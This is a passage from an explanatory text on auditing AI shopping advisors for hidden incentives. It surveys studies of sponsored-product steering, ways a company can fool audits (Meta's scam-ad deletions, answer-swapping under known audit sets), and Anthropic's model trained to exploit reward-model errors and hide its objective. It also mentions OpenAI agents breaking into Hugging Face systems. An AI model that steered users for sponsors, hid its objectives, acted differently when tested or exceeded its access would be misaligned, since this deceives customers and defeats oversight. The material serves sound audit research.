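An advisor may ask questions before recommending anything, and a badly chosen question can decide the outcome. Li tested this in a small simulation. A language model, GPT-6 Sol, wrote one question for a simulated shopper choosing between two products. A separate session of the model then recommended a product based on the shopper's truthful answer, without information about which one had a sponsor. Li had fixed the shopper's preferences beforehand and could therefore calculate how good each recommendation was.

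After neutral questions, the sponsored product was recommended in 40% of the 40 test cases. In a second version, Li told the questioning model that the platform benefited from the sponsored product but that the model should remain helpful, and every recommendation stayed the same. In a third version, Li told the model to ask about the sponsored product's greatest strength but not its rival's. The sponsored product was then recommended in 70% of cases, and the outcome was worse in 12 cases and better in none.

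The third version shows that a one-sided question can steer a recommender that has no bias of its own. It doesn't show that a model would ask such a question without being told to, and the second version suggests that this model wouldn't. But 40 cases without a change are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The cases came from only 20 combinations of product and shopper, and if the combinations should be counted instead, the limit is about 14%.

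The mild instruction to the booking assistants had a much larger effect. But those assistants were asked to give sponsors priority and made the recommendation themselves, whereas Li told the model only that the platform would benefit and allowed it only to ask a question. The models were also different, so we can't tell from the two studies which of these differences mattered.

An auditor can't always detect this kind of steering by reading the conversation. In one of Li's examples, headphones A are much better on one feature, headphones B are much more comfortable, and the two have the same battery life. The model asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. One shopper cares mostly about comfort. Another cares most about the feature the model didn't mention, then comfort, then battery life. Both truthfully answer "comfort", and the model tells both to buy B. On a scale where higher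 is better, B scores 0.801 for the first shopper and A scores 0.530. For the second shopper, B scores 0.525 and A scores 0.760.

The two transcripts are identical, so an auditor can't tell from them alone which shopper lost out. She can tell if she invented the shoppers herself, and she can also examine the question itself. A judging model examined 20 of the conversations with one-sided questions and rated every final recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, although at least five shoppers had clearly lost out. But it also reported that the question had missed the main trade-off in all 20 conversations.

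### Random sponsorship with human buyers

Those shoppers were simulated. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) instead had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495, believing they would receive the one they chose. Some used an ordinary search engine. The others talked to one of five language models, which could search the catalogue and received five books per search. The researchers' software picked a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored.

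| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

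(The researchers asked each participant which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of those books that really had a sponsor, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.)

Sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no better than the others and no closer to what people wanted. If sponsorship had no influence, about 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book. A rate well above that, such as 61.2%, must come from the promotion. Ordinary sales records don't allow this inference, because publishers may pay to promote the books they expect to sell best. Random sponsorship also means the auditor doesn't need to know which book is right for each reader, which would be very hard to find out.

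Random sponsorship reveals whether an advisor steers readers, but not whether the steering harms them, since the sponsored book may have suited them just as well. Salvi and colleagues let people exchange their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books had sponsors, that share fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion and by about one point in the search group.

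The models mostly praised the sponsored books and either attached warnings to the others or described them in a few flat words. They rarely invented facts about the books, and each description could be fair by itself, so only someone who compared the descriptions could see the bias.

### Why complaints can't replace an audit

Only 22.3% of the people whom a model had openly tried to persuade reported any bias afterwards, even though the survey asked about it directly. A real customer would have to notice the bias without being asked and then complain. Likewise, most of the actors who visited financial advisers in Boston would have gone back with their own money.

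People also report bias when there is little or none. In the search group, those who reported bias were right about only 24.4% of the books they named, which is close to chance. Dividing the group's detection score by this figure suggests that about 12% of the group reported bias, compared with 14.6% when the model tried to persuade people without being noticed.

By the approximation used earlier for test queries, an auditor would need to survey about 2,500 people in each of the two groups to reliably detect a difference this small. She would need only about 100 per group if she instead compared how often people chose sponsored books (22.4% versus 40.7%).

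Simulated buyers make such comparisons easier to run, but the results are harder to interpret. In *TourMart* (Liu, 2026), a language model wrote messages for a travel agency that earned commission, and a second model read them as a simulated traveller. Across 143 pairs matched on traveller and package, the sales message raised the acceptance rate by 7.69 percentage points compared with a plain list of facts. Liu attributes the difference to the commission. But the list of facts contained no sales language, so a cheerful message from a model with no commission might have done as well. The study also used only travellers who were close to accepting, so the figure doesn't apply to travellers in general.

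### Testing the product people use

In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the model's instructions. An auditor can usually do this only through a programming interface (API), which lets software developers send a model their own system prompt and queries. Ordinary customers use a website or an app, where the company adds its own instructions, search tools and advertisements. An auditor can invent a customer or a question there, but can't control the sponsorships.

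In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues compared website and API access in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. They put each of 117 real questions about what to buy three times to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, their APIs, and Google's AI Overviews, collecting 1,536 responses. They sent each API query less than a third of a second after capturing the website's answer. On average, ChatGPT's website and API shared only 12.0% of their cited web domains, and Gemini's shared 14.8%.

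Some of the mismatch between the website's sources and the API's is ordinary variation. When the researchers asked the ChatGPT website the same question twice, the two answers shared only 26.0% of their source domains. For the Gemini website, the figure was 29.8%. Website and API answers still differ more than two answers from the same website do. But this comparison covers only sources, so it doesn't show that the website and API recommend different products. The researchers also couldn't confirm which model the ChatGPT website was running.

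The recommended products also vary when the same request is repeated. Two lists from the ChatGPT website for the same question shared, on average, only 17.8% of their products, although inconsistent product names make this figure too low. An auditor who changes a customer's profile once and gets a different product has therefore learned almost nothing about the profile's effect. She has to repeat the request many times with each profile and compare how often each product appears.

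Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues didn't vary incentives or customer profiles, and they used the chatbots without logging in, so their audit can't establish whether either company steers its customers. The question is becoming more pressing because OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026. At the end of that month, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which requires OpenAI to undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. If OpenAI cooperated, an auditor could randomise sponsorship in the real product, as Salvi and colleagues did in their bookshop.

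### Planted incentives and unknown ones

When researchers plant an incentive, they know which product the advisor should favour if the incentive works. Their results show how far a model will follow an operator's instruction at the user's expense, but not whether it would favour anyone without that instruction. The results still matter to customers because operators can write such instructions whenever they like. Models don't always comply; Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, declined to promote payday lenders.

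A model can also favour sponsors when nobody has asked it to. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests AI agents that shop for users in a simulated online shop. GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low reasoning setting, made the best purchase every time without sponsored listings, but 63.3% of the time once the shop added them near the top of its search results. Moving a worse product into a sponsored slot raised purchases of it from 0 out of 60 to 48 out of 60. The incentive belonged to the shop, not the model, and the model may simply have taken a prominent position as a sign of quality. It resembles the honest advisor with a faulty sensor, because judging by its purchases alone, it would seem to work for the sponsors.

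Finding an incentive that nobody planted is harder, because the auditor has to guess what to look for. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (2026) examines an obvious suspicion, that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google favour their own makers when users ask which AI system to use for tasks such as coding or mathematics. Each company profits if its model does this, so researchers don't need to plant an incentive, and they can compare each model with those from the other companies.

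Most incentives are less obvious. An auditor might test whether the advice favours certain brands, sellers, prices or countries of origin. As with pairs of receivers, each extra feature she tests brings another chance of a false alarm. She will also miss any incentive that depends on a feature she didn't think of.

Planting incentives in a model can help an auditor estimate how often she misses them. A colleague can secretly instruct the model to favour a particular seller, and the auditor can then try to identify the seller. If she succeeds in only three out of ten such trials, finding no hidden incentive in a real product is weak evidence that it has none.

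## Whether tests can be hidden or made costly to cheat

An auditor may get misleading answers because the model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, or because the company that runs the model sees her queries and changes the answers. More realistic wording might solve the first problem, but a company that recognises her account can still change the answers. The model can also behave better on apparent tests when the company passes on every answer unchanged. The auditor therefore has to keep signs of a test out of her prompts and hide her identity from the company.

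### When the company knows the questions

Meta's Ad Library is a public database of the advertisements on its platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. A Reuters investigation from the end of 2025, which appears in Malay Mail's *‘Not findable’* (2026), uses internal Meta documents to describe how the company responded when Japanese regulators searched the database for scam ads. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find such ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent.

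Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement. Japan didn't introduce the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared, and Meta added the tactic to a "playbook" for other countries.

Meta replied that this is not misleading, because an ad deleted from the library also disappears from its platforms. The deletions did remove some real scams. But if, to use invented figures, there were 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' searches found 500, deleting those 500 would cut the regulators' count to zero and the true number by only 5%. The documents also describe the aim as making such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", which is hard to reconcile with an ordinary clean-up.

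The European Commission has since made a preliminary finding that Meta broke EU law in its handling of scam ads, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*. Meta firmly rejects the finding. The case concerns how Meta assesses and limits such ads, so it doesn't settle whether the Japanese search results were misleading.

Here the company knew which items someone would check, and no model detected that it was being tested. If a company that runs an AI advisor learned that an auditor always asks about a certain kitchen scale, it could likewise correct only the advice on that scale.

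### Models that could have answered differently

In 2022 Yan and Zhang proposed a defence called *manipulation-proof auditing*. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) explain and test its limits in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* The work concerns classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, such as loan applications to accept or reject. The auditor usually measures how much the share of people accepted differs between two groups, such as men and women.

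In this framework, the company may replace its model after showing it to the auditor. The auditor can repeat her questions later, so the replacement must give the same answers. She also knows what kind of model the company uses. She considers the gap for every model of that kind that fits the answers, and finds the largest difference between any two of these gaps. If this difference is small, the company can't gain much by switching.

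How well this works depends on how flexible the models are. Suppose there are 1,000 products and an advisor must recommend exactly the products above some quality cutoff. The auditor can find the cutoff with about ten questions by halving the range each time, and she then knows the advice on all 1,000 products. But if the advisor can treat each product separately, she learns its advice on only ten products from ten questions.

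Godinot and colleagues prove a general version of this for classifiers. If the company's models can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing queries beats picking them at random, and random queries give little protection. Suppose there are 10,000 possible queries, half from each group, and the auditor checks 200 from each. Even if she finds no gap, the company could switch to a model with a gap of 0.96, because it is still free to change the 96% of each group's answers that she didn't check.

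This is the worst case. A company that retrains its model to do well on 400 questions will probably improve some of its other answers too. But it can instead leave the model alone and add a filter that changes only the answers it expects someone to check. Godinot and colleagues also tested common types of classifier and found that the more easily a type could fit arbitrary answers, the harder it was to audit robustly. Language models can fit arbitrary answers very easily, so an auditor can't expect to infer a model's unaudited advice from a few well-chosen questions.

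### What the auditor keeps to herself

The company Yan and Zhang study answers truthfully during the audit and cheats later. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that gives the auditor false answers during the audit but still gives its ordinary users the real ones.

The auditor has a set of cases whose right answers she knows. She passes the company only if its answers are fair and mostly agree with hers. She must keep her set private, because a company that knows it can choose answers that meet both conditions, if such answers exist.

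Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained models to predict employment from US census data and to recognise features in photographs of celebrities. The company could typically hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the task was to recognise a smile, the gap it could hide shrank to zero as the audit grew from 100 to 5,000 cases. Good models make few mistakes on this task, so the auditor could treat a modest number of errors as suspicious. On the other tasks, the company could still hide some gap even from the largest audits.

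The paper shows that if the right answers are perfectly fair, this method gives the auditor no chance of detecting the manipulation, because false answers that remove the gap don't conflict with what she knows. This weakness matters a great deal for advice because the paid advisor's company is in a similar position. It would cheat by replacing biased recommendations with honest ones, which makes the advice more accurate, so an auditor who secretly knows which products are good would find nothing wrong. To catch this, she needs to know what the advisor tells ordinary customers.

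An auditor who sees only the company's answers is unlikely to detect cheating. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained detectors to spot false answers from 1,500 small classifiers. Each false answer was the classifier's response to a similar case that it had classified the opposite way. Detectors that saw only the final yes or no did no better than guessing (AUROC of about 0.50), however many queries they had.

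The detectors did better with access to the model's workings. Their average AUROC rose by 0.08 when they could see the model's raw score, by another 0.06 with the layer of internal activity nearest the output, and by 0.05 with the layer nearest the input. Goyal and colleagues argue that a developer can easily flip an answer but would find it harder to fake the many layers of activity behind it.

Companies rarely grant that much access. Goyal and colleagues describe an outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices but couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

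### Hiding which answers count

Another approach is to let the company see all the questions but not which ones the auditor will use. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for this and cites the Meta case as a motive.

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large candidate set, for example 2,000 cases.
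2. The company answers all of them and sends the auditor a short code computed from its answers. If it later changes an answer, the auditor can detect that the code no longer matches.
3. The auditor picks 400 cases at random and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which they are.
4. She calculates the gap between the groups and compares it with the largest gap she allows.

The third step uses *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in a database without revealing which entry. The company arranges its answers in a table. The auditor encrypts a list with a 1 for the column she wants and a 0 for every other column. The company multiplies its table by the encrypted list, which it can't read. The zeros remove the unwanted columns, and only the auditor can decrypt the column that remains. Speed isn't an obstacle, since in tests a lookup took about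 28 milliseconds in a database of 128 mebibytes and 3.6 seconds in one of 8 gibibytes.

The protocol matters because a company that knows the audit set can pass by changing very few answers. It must change at least (d − ε) × n_min answers, rounded up, where d is the true gap, ε is the largest gap allowed and n_min is the number of cases in the smaller group. With 400 cases split evenly and a gap 0.01 above the limit, that is 0.01 × 200, or two answers. If the smaller group has only 40 cases, changing one answer is enough.

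To catch such changes, the auditor includes some check items, which are cases where she already knows the model's ordinary answer, for instance because she asked the public version of the service. If the company changes m of n answers, there are k check items, and each has a chance h of being indistinguishable from the other cases, the probability that she catches at least one change is

1 − (1 − hm/n)ᵏ.

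If she uses 20 perfectly disguised check items (h = 1) and the company changes two of 400 answers, she has only about a 10% chance of catching it. If the company had to change 40 of the 400, her chance would be 88%.

The chance of detection depends on the share of answers changed. Forty changes among 2,000 answers give a detection probability of only 33%, so a larger candidate set doesn't by itself make detection more likely. It does keep the company from knowing what gap the auditor will find in her random sample. If the company brings the gap in the whole set down exactly to the limit, her sample will show a gap above the limit about half the time, so the company has to overcorrect to be safe.

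The table shows how this affects the company's chances. It uses a normal approximation and assumes that the auditor allows a gap of 0.1, the true gap is 0.11, and each group gets a yes about half the time.

| Answers the company changes | Chance that the gap looks acceptable | Chance that 20 check items miss the changes | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 400, audit set known | 100% | 90% | 90% |
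| None, audit set hidden | 41% | 100% | 41% |
| 10 of 2,000, audit set hidden | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| 40 of 2,000, audit set hidden | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 84 of 2,000, audit set hidden | 95% | 42% | 40% |

About 40 changes is the company's best choice, and this raises its chance of getting through from 41% to only 50%. When it knows the audit set, two changes get it through 90% of the time. Hiding the set therefore makes cheating hardly worthwhile in this example. (An honest company with the same gap would also pass 41% of the time, because 400 cases are too few to measure an excess of 0.01.)

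The paper's own theorem gives a larger number of changes. Let N_min be the number of cases in the smaller group of the whole candidate set, and η the risk of failing that the company will accept. Godinot and colleagues prove that the company can keep to that risk by changing

(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/η) / n_min)) × N_min

answers. For a 5% risk, this comes to 220 of the 2,000, and 20 check items would then catch the company 90% of the time. The paper treats this figure as the least the company must do, but the proof shows only that 220 changes are enough. By the calculation behind the table, 84 would do. The formula also applies here only if the auditor allows a gap of at least 0.21, which would be a very lenient audit.

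Godinot and colleagues trained classifiers on data about credit-card defaults, reoffending and hate speech. They assumed that the company wanted to hide half of its gap and that each check item had an 80% chance of going unnoticed. The table gives three of their seven settings, with 50 check items.

| Data and groups compared | Changes needed: set known / hidden | Detection: set known / hidden |
|---|---|---|
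| Reoffending, by race | 39 / 156 | 68% / 90% |
| Credit-card defaults, by gender | 38 / 152 | 20% / 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 / 26 | 1.5% / 2.8% |

With fewer check items, hiding the set roughly doubled the chance of detection in every setting. These rates were calculated from the formulas, not measured from observed attempts to cheat. In all seven settings, the theorem's formula gave a negative gap, which is impossible. The researchers therefore assumed that the company would remove its whole gap instead of half, which doubles the share of answers it changes. A company that accepted more risk would change fewer answers, so the doubling is a rough upper estimate of the benefit.

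Even if the audit set is perfectly hidden, a company could copy Meta's tactic on a larger scale. It could correct its answers to all 2,000 candidate cases, for ordinary users as well as the auditor, and every check item would then match. The company gives up little by doing this if customers rarely ask about those cases. Godinot and colleagues therefore warn that the candidate set must cover a meaningful part of what the company does.

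### From classifiers to advice

All of these results concern classifiers, and none of the papers tests written advice. Godinot and colleagues say their protocol should extend to other measures and to more than two possible answers, but applying it to an advisor requires a further inference.

The inference looks promising when the company has a lot of steering to hide. Suppose the candidate set is all bad products and the auditor retrieves the advice on 400 of them. The paid advisor in the running example recommends about 171. If the auditor allows 5%, or 20 recommendations, a company that knows the set has to change about 150 answers (38%) to pass. Five perfectly disguised check items would catch the company 91% of the time.

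However, this assumes that the same question always gets the same answer. The paid advisor picks its bad recommendations at random, and language models also vary their replies. If an ordinary customer gets a bad product recommendation and the auditor doesn't, that one mismatch proves nothing, so the auditor has to compare rates. By the approximation used earlier, she needs about 16 queries of each kind to tell a rate of 3/7 (43%) from 5%. If the company only lowers its rate from 3/7 to 2/7 during the audit, she needs about 170 of each.

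The protocol also doesn't stop a model from behaving differently when a case looks like a test. The model has to answer every candidate case, and if all of them look artificial, it may behave well on all of them.

### Replaying real conversations

To keep the model from suspecting a test, the auditor can use questions that real customers have asked. In 2025, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI built evaluations from conversations that took place in ordinary use. In the simplest version, the tester deletes the model's last reply from a real conversation and has the model write a new one, which the customer never sees.

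This should keep the distance between tests and ordinary use small, which limits how much the advice can differ between the two. The distance isn't zero, though, because a search tool may return this month's prices for a question asked last spring.

The auditor can no longer choose the state. Suppose 10% of customers are demanding, meaning they need to be 75% sure before they buy, and 70% of the products people ask about are bad. Then only 7% of conversations involve both a demanding customer and a bad product, so she has to go through about 510 conversations to find the 36 she needs. If one conversation in 1,000 concerns an unmistakably bad product, she needs about 6,000 to find six. She also has to find out for herself whether each product was good.

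Unedited replays are still partly passive observation, because customers chose what to ask about. The auditor can fix this by changing one detail, such as replacing "I'll take your word for it" with "I'd need to see proof", and comparing the replies to the two versions. But each edit may introduce a clue that the conversation is a test, such as a customer who demands proof in one sentence and accepts a doubtful claim in the next.

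A replay also ends after one reply, since the customer isn't there to answer, so it can't reveal an advisor that starts with fair advice and builds up to a sale over several turns. Another model could play the customer, but that brings back the risk that the advisor detects the test.

The company holds the conversations, so this method hides nothing from it. The company could hand over only flattering conversations, or answer the replays with a more honest model. The oblivious protocol could help if the auditor and the company used a large random sample of real conversations as the candidate set, although nobody appears to have tried this with an advisor.

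People asking what to buy may mention an illness, a debt or a relative's problems. The auditor should therefore use only conversations that people have agreed to share, and remove names and other identifying details first. She may not need to see the text at all if the company's systems can count the recommendations for her. However, people who agree to share their conversations may be more trusting than those who refuse, and trust is one of the things she wants to study. Removing details can also remove whatever the advisor was responding to, such as the customer's age or income.

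### Accounts that look like customers

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on the company can secretly open ordinary accounts and ask for advice as a customer would. Only this method can hide the test from both the company and the model. It is also the best source of check items, because it shows the advice ordinary customers get.

The disguise can fail. Meta didn't need to identify individual regulators, because it could see which searches were popular. A company could likewise notice many new accounts asking similar questions, or accounts that share a payment card. If an account starts to look odd after ten questions, the auditor needs eight accounts for the comparison that takes 72 queries, and 34 for the one that takes 340. If the advisor keeps customer histories, each account also needs a believable one.

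She can invent a customer this way, but she has little control over the product. The advisor may look up a real kitchen scale in the company's catalogue and find that it passed the accuracy test she says it failed. To control the state fully, she would have to put a bad product on sale, and then a real customer might buy it. She can't set commissions or sponsorships either.

Covert accounts raise fewer privacy problems than replays because every customer is fictional. But they involve deceiving the company, whose terms may forbid fake accounts. A regulator can permit its auditors to use them, but an independent researcher may face legal risk.

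### Small random changes in live traffic

The auditor can also experiment on real conversations, if the company lets her. Suppose a shop already pays a commission on a fifth of its products. She can have its software randomly choose which of several similar products carry the commission that week, then see which ones the advisor recommends. The customers are real and commissions are routine, so the advisor has little evidence that it is being tested. Salvi and colleagues randomized sponsorship in the same way, but with people who had joined a study.

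Unlike replays, this method gives the auditor true random assignment without invented text and lets her follow a conversation through to the purchase. But it allows the narrowest range of states, because real people act on the advice. She can change the order of a list or which of two similar products pays more, but she can't tell the advisor that a dangerous heater is safe or hide a defect.

Small changes usually have small effects. By the usual approximation, detecting a difference of one percentage point in the paid advisor's rate requires about 38,000 conversations for each version, or 76,000 in all. A service with a million suitable conversations a day could run the experiment on 1% of them and finish in about eight days, but a small shop might never collect enough conversations.

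If the advisor steers people, some customers will buy a worse product because of the auditor's coin toss. Without the experiment, the advisor would have steered other customers toward other products for the commission, so the total harm may be no greater, but those who lose out haven't agreed to it. The auditor can limit their losses by choosing products of similar price and quality, offering refunds, and stopping as soon as the effect is clear.

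Asking for consent is awkward because a specific warning, such as "we may have changed which product pays a commission", would put customers on their guard, and they might repeat it to the advisor. A reasonable compromise is to tell customers in general terms that the shop runs such experiments, let them opt out, and explain the details afterwards. As with replays, customers who opt out may differ from those who stay.

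The company has to know about the experiment, so it could make the advisor more honest while the experiment lasts. The auditor can discourage this by running the experiment permanently on a small share of conversations. The company would then have to keep the advisor honest permanently or treat the experimental conversations differently from the rest. The auditor could check for different treatment by comparing the advice in those conversations with the advice given to her covert accounts.

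## When changed advice justifies a claim about an objective

Suppose an auditor has hidden her test well enough to trust the answers, and she finds that the advisor recommends 3/7 of the bad products to trusting customers but only 1/7 to demanding ones. The paid advisor in the running example would do this, but so might an advisor with no interest in sales. The auditor can conclude that the advice depends on who asks, but she has to rule out other explanations before concluding that it serves the commission.

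Suppose, using invented figures, that she initially thinks one advisor in ten serves a commission. If 90% of those advisors would treat the two groups differently, and 30% of the others would too for some other reason, finding the difference raises the chance that this advisor serves a commission to only 25%. She then moves the commission to another product, and the advice follows it. If 80% of commission-serving advisors would do this but only 4% of the others, the chance rises to 87%. Moving the commission provides stronger evidence because advisors who don't serve a commission would rarely change their advice to follow it.

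### Five other explanations

An auditor can't always move the commission and may not know who pays it, but she can still test the main alternative explanations one at a time.

| Explanation | How it could produce the difference | Further test | Result that favours this explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The advisor checks a product more carefully when a customer demands proof | Show the advisor alone a report of the defect | It stops recommending the product to anyone |
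| Stereotype | It assumes that trusting customers are old or want something simple | State the same age, budget and needs in both profiles | The difference disappears |
| Flattery | Trusting customers sound keen, and it agrees with them | Have the customer favour a product that pays no commission | It recommends the customer's favourite |
| Operator's instruction | The system prompt names a brand to promote to receptive customers | Delete the instruction or name another brand | The preference disappears or moves |
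| Habit from training data | It repeats a famous name unless someone questions it | Exchange the names of two products | The recommendation follows the name |

Flattery is the hardest of these to distinguish from the pursuit of a commission, because a seller may flatter in order to sell. This is probably why the Indian insurance agents went along with customers' mistaken beliefs. The auditor can remove this incentive by having the customer promise to buy whatever the advisor recommends. A seller then gains nothing by agreeing with her and recommends the product that pays the best commission, while a flatterer still recommends the product she already favours.

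The test in the table may also fail to rule out a stereotype as the explanation if the advisor ignores what the profile says about age and needs. The auditor can then reverse the facts, making the trusting customer a young engineer, and see whether the advice changes.

If deleting the operator's instruction removes the preference, the model didn't bring it, but customers still get the advice that the instruction produces.

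Several explanations can hold at once, so the auditor should measure how much of the difference in advice remains after each test. She has better evidence of an objective if the advisor changes its methods but always reaches the same outcome. For example, a single habit wouldn't explain an advisor that promotes a sponsored product by praising it to one customer, hiding its price from another and warning a third about its rivals.

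### A preference worth less than a tenth of a star

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) found that language models had a very strong preference for real skincare brands over invented ones, but this preference turned out not to be much of an objective. They gave three models sets of ten products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from brands they had invented. The products in each set had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

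That result alone does not show that the models were working for CeraVe. When Chu and Hou offered only two products and gave the invented brand clearly better specifications, the models chose the real brand about 3% of the time. The researchers then varied the size of the advantage. When the invented brand's rating was a tenth of a star higher, the models chose it 64% of the time on average, up from 6% when the ratings were equal.

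Quality works here like the payment in the earlier search for an advisor's objective. The auditor widens the invented brand's rating advantage until the model stops favouring the real one. For GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the real brand's name was worth less than a tenth of a star, since they chose the invented brand 92% and 83% of the time at that gap. Claude Sonnet did so only 22% of the time, and its rate levelled off at 42.5% however large the gap became. Averaging the models therefore obscures how much harder Claude Sonnet's preference was to overcome, at least when only the rating differed.

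A habit of repeating familiar names would explain most of these results, but so would a reasonable inference that a known brand is safer when nothing else distinguishes the products. Chu and Hou found some support for the view that the models use evidence of quality, even if they evaluate it badly. When they added invented clinical evidence or similar claims of authority to the unknown brand's description, the models chose that brand 73% of the time, although the specifications were still identical.

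An auditor could separate habit from inference by telling the model that one factory makes all ten products from the same formula. The brand name would then carry no information about quality, so a model that still chose CeraVe every time would be following a habit. Chu and Hou did check whether the models relied on remembered product details. In the 21 cases where a model chose the real brand despite its worse specifications, no answer mentioned a feature that wasn't in the prompt. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out unstated associations.

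The preference could still affect many sales. Competing moisturisers often have nearly the same ingredients, so a model that favours one brand only to break ties may recommend that brand often.

### A model with a planted objective

Researchers can check whether an audit reaches the right explanation only if they already know the objective. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic therefore deliberately gave a model an objective.

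Language models get part of their training from a *reward model*, a second model that learns to imitate human judgement and scores their answers. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in three ways:

1. They gave it documents that described the 52 errors as real.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of them, so that it would put chocolate in an omelette.
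3. They trained it never to admit why it did this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

Marks and colleagues held back five errors from training and introduced new ones during testing, and the model exploited errors that it had never been trained to exploit. The only connection between chocolate in an omelette and a naming style in computer code is the model's belief that reward models score both highly. They concluded that the model had learned to seek high scores. This is strong evidence of an objective, because 47 separate habits wouldn't have led the model to exploit an error outside its training.

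Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and a sample of its training data. The fourth could only query the model through an API. Only the three teams with internal access succeeded.

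All three winning teams found the small part of the training data that described the errors. They could then read the full list of errors or ask the model about reward models. On the fastest team, one researcher took 90 minutes using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features it activated until one led to the documents.

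### What the comparison of techniques found

Marks and colleagues also compared eight auditing techniques (Anthropic's summary says nine in one place). They found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar to the same sentence worked as well as the autoencoder. The fastest team may therefore not have extracted anything the model was concealing.

The autoencoder did better when the researchers started from the behaviour. Searching the data for text like the omelette recipe produced only more recipes. But while the model wrote the recipe, features for reward-model errors were active alongside features for cooking. The researchers switched the error features on and off and showed that these features caused the model to add chocolate.

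The model had learned to keep its secret only when speaking as the assistant, so the researchers also had it write the user's next message or complete a third-person sentence about "the assistant". The first technique revealed information about the reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples, and the second in 11.4%. Neither technique requires the weights, but both require more control than a chatbot's website usually gives.

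### What questions and answers can establish

The game alone doesn't prove that access decided the result. If one of four equally good teams was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. The winners also had both weights and data, so we can't tell whether the weights alone would have been enough. Anthropic advises against strong conclusions about the teams' relative performance.

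The game shows how an audit limited to questions and answers can fail. Anyone who asked this model for recipes could notice that it added chocolate, but chocolate in a recipe doesn't suggest that reward models are the cause. An auditor who had thought of reward models could have tested the idea in an ordinary chat by telling the model about an invented reward-model error and seeing whether it began to exploit it. A question-and-answer audit can measure harm and test an objective the auditor already suspects. It is much weaker at helping her find one she doesn't suspect, so a clean result covers only the objectives she thought to test.

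Asking the model about its objective doesn't solve this. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, put 22 yes-or-no questions to an ordinary Llama-3.3-70B model with no planted objective. It reports that the model falsely confessed on four of them and even claimed to have a hidden objective. A guilty model may also fail to confess. *Split Personality Training* (2026) found that a copy of the reward-seeking model admitted exploiting errors 0% of the time when asked, unless the researchers added a separately trained honest persona.

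Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues made that copy by repeating the training on Llama 3.3 70B. They released it in December 2025, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Their model also exploited errors it hadn't practised exploiting. A version trained only to copy high-scoring answers generalised worse, which suggests it had learned more habits and less of an objective. An auditor who tested only the practised behaviours could easily miss this difference.

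After training the model to conceal its objective, Sheshadri and colleagues found that it almost never revealed the objective under questioning, even when the automated questioner had been given the answer. Having the model write the user's message or complete a sentence in the third person also stopped working. But one autoencoder feature became active when the model exploited errors as varied as unnecessary decimal places and irrelevant film recommendations. In the original model, the feature responded to chemistry and machine learning, so an auditor might not have understood it. The researchers already knew the objective when they found the feature, and they didn't run a blind game to test whether it would have helped.

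### Fourteen behaviours and 56 models

Testing on one planted objective can't show which auditing methods work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or trying to make users emotionally attached. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the models not to confess.

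An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The table shows some of its results across all 56 models.

| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model that wrote many fragments of text for the target to complete | 58.0% |
| A second model that set up many conversations in which the target wrote the user's message | 53.2% |
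| A second model that wrote many opening words for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| A change to the target's internal activity, meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
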